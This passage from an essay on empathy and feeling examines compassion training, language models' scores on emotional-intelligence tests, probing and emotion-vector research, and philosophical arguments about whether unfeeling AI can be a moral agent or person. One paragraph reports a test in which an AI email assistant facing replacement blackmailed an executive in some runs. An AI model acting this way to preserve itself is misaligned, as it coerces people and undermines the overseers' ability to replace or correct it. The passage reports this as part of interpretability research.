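If doctors could keep their concern and lose most of their distress, they might not have to choose between Osler and Halpern. *Empathy in Clinical Practice* (Gleichgerrcht and Decety, 2013), a survey of 7,584 practising physicians, suggests that concern and distress are separable. Satisfaction from helping people was associated with concern for others and with seeing things from their perspective, while burnout and related problems were associated more with personal distress and alexithymia. But women reported more concern than men, and the researchers linked this to a range of negative feelings. A survey also can't show that lowering a doctor's distress would leave her concern intact.

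Olga Klimecki, Susanne Leiberg, Matthieu Ricard and Tania Singer tested this more directly in an experiment published in 2014. The participants were a few dozen women. One group first practised sharing other people's suffering, and later practised compassion, or feeling warmth and goodwill towards people who suffer. Ricard is a Buddhist monk, and the compassion training drew on the loving-kindness exercises that Buddhist teachers use alongside equanimity. A comparison group had two rounds of memory training instead. None of the training was specific to medicine. Before the training and after each round, everyone watched short videos, some showing people in distress, and rated their own feelings while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

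After learning to share suffering, the first group felt worse when they watched the videos, and showed more activity in the anterior insula and a neighbouring region that often responds to others' pain. After the compassion training, their negative feelings fell back and their positive feelings rose. Activity increased in different regions, some of them associated with reward and affiliation. The memory group showed no such pattern, so seeing more videos of the same kind probably doesn't explain the change.

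The result supports Bloom's view, within limits. Everyone in the first group learned to share suffering before they learned compassion, so their distress may have fallen partly because they had stopped practising something that made them miserable. A group given only the compassion training would have helped to settle this. The participants also knew what each course was meant to make them feel, which may have influenced their ratings. The compassion training brought their distress back down but didn't eliminate it, so the study doesn't show that people stay concerned when they feel no distress.

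The researchers also didn't test whether the women helped anyone, although an earlier experiment by three of the four had found that a short course of compassion training made people more helpful to strangers in a computer game. They didn't ask the women to judge how much the people in the videos were suffering. Someone who feels warm while watching an injured man might look at him longer and notice more. She might also feel so much better than he does that she underestimates his pain, without realizing it, however much she wishes him well.

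## Whether artificial systems can understand feelings they may not have

Unlike a doctor who takes compassion training, a chatbot that consoles a patient may have no feelings, and nobody has found a way to settle whether it does. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) review the dispute in *Artificial Persons*. Some philosophers think there is a real chance that AI systems already have experiences or soon will. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on biological mechanisms and not on computation alone. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that experts don't know whether AI systems are conscious and that society isn't going to find out.

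Current systems have not been proven to lack feelings. Most are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model that recognizes people's feelings well would show that an unfeeling being can do so, but only if the model really is unfeeling.

Suppose a user tells a model that her dog of fourteen years died this morning. Anyone can judge the model's behaviour, such as whether its reply is kind. The model may also represent her sadness internally, and researchers with access to the model can look for that representation. But neither a kind reply nor a representation of sadness shows whether the model experiences any feeling itself.

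### Scores on tests of emotional intelligence

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests that psychologists use on people. Two of the tests are about identifying what someone in a short story feels. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The other three are about how best to handle an emotion, for instance when a colleague who has lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores come from earlier studies, mostly of university students.

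| Task | Models | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Naming an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Naming a blend of two emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Choosing what someone in an upsetting situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing someone else's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The full questions for the first three tests are online, so the models may have been trained on them. But the questions about regulating one's own emotions are under copyright, and the models' lead was larger on those than on any of the first three tests. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation, although copyrighted text can still end up in training data.

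A more serious limitation is that the people in these stories are fictional. The tests' designers took the right answers from experts or from psychological theories about what causes each emotion and how to deal with conflict. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with psychologists about how emotions usually work. This knowledge is useful, but it isn't empathic accuracy, because a real person in Alfonso's position might have been fond of the old tyrant.

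For *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), Williams and Rosman tested eleven models of very different sizes in 2024. On the test with Alfonso in it, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 80% and psychology students in Sydney scored 71%. Three of the smaller models scored between 15% and 24%, about the same as guessing. On a test about white lies, double bluffs and similar situations, three large models scored perfectly. Williams and Rosman report that these models outperformed humans, but the highest-scoring human group in the comparison was British eight-year-olds.

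The models did worse with pictures. Williams and Rosman showed three of them photographs of eyes expressing six emotions. GPT-4o averaged 83% and Italian master's students averaged 67%, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o recognised sadness and surprise every time but fear only half the time, which was worse than the students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happiness in only 6% of the happy eyes. These two models did about as well as the students on written situations, so their ability to identify emotions from text evidently didn't carry over to photographs of eyes.

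Much more capable models have since replaced most of these, so the low scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The high scores show that even 2024 models could answer many written questions about emotion better than most people.

### When a model fills in an empathy questionnaire

Williams and Rosman also gave the models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which respondents rate how often they share other people's feelings and care about them. Psychology undergraduates average about 45 out of 64, while the models scored between 0 and 14. Williams and Rosman concluded that models are weak in affective empathy and attributed this to a lack of genuine emotional experience.

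A lack of feelings doesn't explain scores this low. Five of the eleven models scored 0, whereas someone who answered at random would average 32. Half of the questionnaire's 16 statements describe a lack of empathy, such as becoming irritated when someone cries, and respondents gain points by rejecting them. To score 0, a respondent has to say that she is never upset to see someone treated disrespectfully and is always irritated by tears. A philosophical Vulcan is never irritated, so it would score more than 0 if it answered honestly. Perhaps the five models declined to answer and the scoring treated this as zero.

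More sensible scores would still have been weak evidence about whether the model has feelings. A person's answers are evidence about her feelings because she has some access to them, but a model's answers depend on what its developers trained it to say about itself. Here they also depended on an instruction to answer as if it were rating its own emotional experience. A company could raise its model's score to 60 by training it to describe itself as tender-hearted, and this wouldn't prove that the model had begun to share people's pain. Likewise, a score of 14 doesn't prove that a model fails to share people's pain.

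### Finding an emotion inside a model

Researchers can learn more by examining a model's internal activity as it reads. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) studied Llama-3.2-3B, a small model whose inner workings anyone can inspect. They gave it 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the emotion from the model's internal activity.

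The best probe was right 63.6% of the time on descriptions outside its training data, compared with 10% for guessing. But a classifier based only on which words appeared in a description was right 54.6% of the time, so the model's internal activity added only about nine percentage points. The advantage was similar for telling "devastated" from "sad", but absent for telling "terrified" from "afraid".

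Bollepally and colleagues then had the model reply to 200 messages. While composing a reply, it gave emotional words 1.89 times as much "attention" as other words, meaning that they had more weight in determining what it wrote. The model's internal activity usually matched the user's emotion less closely for the reply than for the message. The match fell most for angry and furious users and rose slightly for grateful ones. This pattern could reflect good judgement, since few people want a furious reply to a furious message. It could also come from a general tendency to sound pleasant, or from the instruction to act as a medical assistant.

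Bollepally and colleagues use "affective empathy" to mean producing a suitable reply, which is a much weaker sense than the usual one. Their results also don't show that the model's representation of an emotion shapes its reply, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity across the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result was a pattern, or "emotion vector", that they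 could measure in other conversations and also strengthen or weaken.

The vectors reflected more than emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports that she has taken Tylenol and that all her pain has gone. When the researchers changed only the dose in her message, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the activity associated with "terrified" rose. Like Smith's impartial spectator, the model responded to the user's situation and not just to the feelings she expressed.

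When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the model's "blissful" vector while it was reading about an activity, it became more likely to choose that activity over others. Strengthening the "hostile" vector made it less likely to do so. They also tested an earlier version of the model in a scenario where it works as a company's email assistant. It learns that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Across their blackmail tests, strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common.

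This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy that representations of emotion shape what a model does. It also makes language models look less like Vulcans, because the pattern for desperation made the model act rashly, as desperate people do. A system may therefore feel nothing and still make the mistakes that feelings cause in people. That possibility matters to anyone who wants an AI adviser because they expect it to be free of emotional bias.

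Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions", which they say don't imply any subjective experience. They found no lasting mood in the model. Its emotion vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the words at hand, with one set of patterns for whoever was speaking and another for the other party in the conversation. The model used the same patterns for characters with made-up names as for itself and the user. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* points out that it is debatable whether such computations can teach us anything about those in biological brains.

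### Borrowed understanding

The model learned to represent emotions without being explicitly trained to do so. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that models first learn to predict text written by people. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing frustration helps a model predict the customer's next sentence. Developers then train the model to act as a helpful assistant, and it draws on what it has learned about people to play that role.

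*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companions don't care about their users. Developers reward models for replies that people rate highly, and raters sometimes prefer a well-written reply that confirms their beliefs to an accurate one. Training therefore favours warm and agreeable language. The model doesn't wait for users or miss them between messages, because it computes each reply afresh from the text it is given. When a companion seems to send a good-morning message on its own, a separate program has prompted it.

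This is a good reason not to treat a warm reply as evidence of warmth, but a weaker reason to think that the model feels nothing while it is computing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that a model running for only a few minutes could in principle have experiences during those minutes. Fabes and colleagues have a stronger case when they deny that a companion has a continuing concern for anyone.

The history of these models also limits what their success can tell us about detachment.

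1. Language models learned about emotions from people who had them, through what those people wrote and how they rated the models' replies.
2. This material contains much of what people have learned by feeling, such as that grief can return on an anniversary, or that a small insult from a friend can hurt more than a large one from a stranger.
3. So if models feel nothing, their success shows that an unfeeling system can acquire such knowledge from beings that feel.
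4. It doesn't show that anyone could have acquired the knowledge if nobody had ever felt anything.

People arguably borrow most of their understanding too, as civilians do when they learn about war from Marlantes. This is a fair defence of borrowed knowledge, but it doesn't affect the fourth step, because Marlantes had to live through a war before he could write about it. A language model is in much the same position as a Vulcan raised by humans, but it has had millions of teachers.

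Researchers could in principle test how much a model's understanding of feelings depends on people's descriptions of them. They could remove every such description from its training text, leave in the records of injuries and what people did about them, and see whether the model could infer which injuries were worst. Removing the descriptions would be very hard, because traces of what people feel appear in all kinds of writing, from court reports to recipes.

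A simpler test is whether models can go beyond the cases they have read about. Schlegel and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to write new questions for their five tests, along with the right answers. Other people compared its 105 scenarios with the originals and judged that only 12% closely resembled any of them. When 467 people took an original test and its new counterpart, the two versions were about equally difficult on average. The model did more than repeat the cases it had been given, which is some evidence against McDowell's doubt that an outsider could apply evaluative concepts to new cases. But emotion words may be easier to extend to new cases than "cruel", and the model had also learned from many other examples of how people use them.

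Some of the new questions worked better than others. On the test of blended emotions, people chose the official answer 68% of the time for the original questions but only 47% of the time for ChatGPT's. Its questions may have been harder, or some of its answers may have been wrong. The characters are invented, so nobody can ask them what they felt. When a model that may never have felt anything writes both the story and the answer, the main check on the answer is people's own experience of such situations.

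Models also learn people's mistakes. Schlegel and colleagues warn that both the tests and the models' training text are mostly Western, so a model could do well on these tests but still give poor advice to someone from a culture with different rules about showing anger. Dog owners have written at length about their pets' guilty looks, so a model could easily learn to read those looks as guilt too.

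### Animals that write nothing

An octopus can't correct mistakes about its feelings by writing its own account. Researchers have built software to infer animals' feelings directly from their faces, movements or calls, but a person still has to label which examples show good feelings and which show bad ones.

A 2022 study of pigs led by the biologist Elodie Briefer illustrates the difficulty. Her team trained software on more than 7,000 calls they had recorded in situations ranging from suckling and family reunions to fights and castration. The software could tell calls made in good situations from those made in bad ones about 92% of the time. But the researchers had decided which situations were good and bad, so the figure measures how often the software agreed with their labels, and it would have been no lower if the pigs had felt nothing.

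The labels are hard to dispute for castration but would be less secure for an unfamiliar species in an ambiguous situation. If vets label photographs by how much pain they see and tend to underestimate it, the software will too. Researchers can partly avoid this by labelling recordings according to whether an injured animal has had a painkiller. The label then depends on what happened to the animal, not on how it looked. This is the same approach as offering lame chickens drugged feed, and it still assumes that the drug works by relieving felt pain.

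Software might notice differences in recordings of pigs that people can't hear or see, and it would not become bored or upset. Feeling nothing doesn't seem to be a disadvantage for this task. But the people who record the pigs and pay for the work have already decided that a pig's pain is worth detecting, which the software can't do.

### Whether an agent that cannot feel can act for moral reasons

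Some philosophers think an unfeeling machine can't decide what is worth doing. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks us to imagine beings that behave just as we do, giving to charity and betraying their friends, but have no experiences. Vulcans, unlike these zombies, are conscious. But Véliz thinks moral agency depends most on the capacity for pleasure and pain, so her argument would exclude Vulcans as moral agents too.

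1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and is responsible for what it does.
2. A fact is a moral reason for an agent only if the agent cares about it, and a being that can't feel can't care about anything.
3. To be responsible for hurting someone, an agent has to understand what it means to inflict pain, and this requires having felt pain.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

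Véliz accepts that she can't prove the fourth step, but she says she can't prove that rocks don't feel either, and she thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who believes that algorithms do. Readers who find it harder to rule out feeling in current systems than in rocks can still treat her conclusion as conditional on that step.

To support the second step, Véliz describes a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The robot does not know how aching arms feel and has no desire to relieve them. Véliz says the woman's struggle therefore gives the robot no reason to help, and it is only following an instruction. Chalmers could reply that the robot might have a reason if it judged the woman's comfort to be important.

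Véliz also argues that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that algorithms can't evaluate the goals their makers set. Her example is software that finds poor people who might buy expensive and nearly worthless degrees. This part of her argument is out of date. People now change language models' answers every day by arguing with them. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help keeping a game's young, low-income players spending. The model listed the ways this would exploit them and refused.

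Véliz could answer that the refusal only shows what Anthropic trained the model to do. But parents also train children to refuse things, and we don't usually conclude that the children have no reasons of their own. She would have to say that the children came to care and the model didn't. Since the model's behaviour no longer supports her argument, the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that caring requires feeling.

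The third step is too strong. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt bodily pain, but if one of them deliberately broke someone's arm, we would blame him. Véliz could say that grief and fear have taught him enough about suffering. That would save her argument against Vulcans and unfeeling machines, but it raises the question of how much someone must understand about suffering to be responsible. A driver who has never had a serious injury knows that running someone over would hurt them badly and would be wrong. It isn't obvious that we need to ask about her own experience of pain before we hold her responsible.

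The answer matters in practice because, as Véliz points out, if AI systems are not moral agents, someone else has to take responsibility for what they do. A hospital, for example, could not blame its software for sending a patient in severe pain to the back of the queue.

### Persons without feelings

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a very different conclusion, starting from political philosophy. In *Political Liberalism*, John Rawls asked how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality could live together on fair terms. He treated citizens as free and equal persons because they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and be moved to act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which means being able to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile.

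1. Any being that has both moral powers to a sufficient degree counts as a person for the purposes of political justice.
2. A being could have a sense of justice without being able to feel.
3. It could also have a conception of the good without being able to feel.
4. So an AI system that felt nothing could be a person.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current system qualifies. A person exercises the two powers over a whole life, so an artificial one would need memory and stable commitments, which they expect developers would have to build in deliberately. They also don't think artificial persons should simply receive the same rights as humans, because the two groups would differ in what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate.

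The second and third steps raise the dispute about Vulcans again, because Rawls's sense of justice includes an effective desire to act fairly. If Smithies is right, an unfeeling system might pursue fairness as pointlessly as Radioman turns on radios, but if Chalmers is right, judging fairness to be important could be enough.

One could try to block the argument by adding the ability to feel to Rawls's definition of a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that reasonable people disagree about consciousness, and that Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite such disagreements. This gives a state reason not to use feeling as a test of citizenship, but it doesn't show that a being could have a sense of justice without feeling, because feeling may be necessary even if that claim is too controversial to write into law.

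Sentience matters to anyone trying to understand a shrimp, even though critics also complain that focusing on it reduces humans to what they have in common with shrimp. Rawls's sense of justice is about fair cooperation between citizens, and an artificial person could have an excellent one while knowing pain only from what others had written. It might divide the cost of a new harbour fairly among its users and still have to ask someone whether the work would be bad for the octopuses there.
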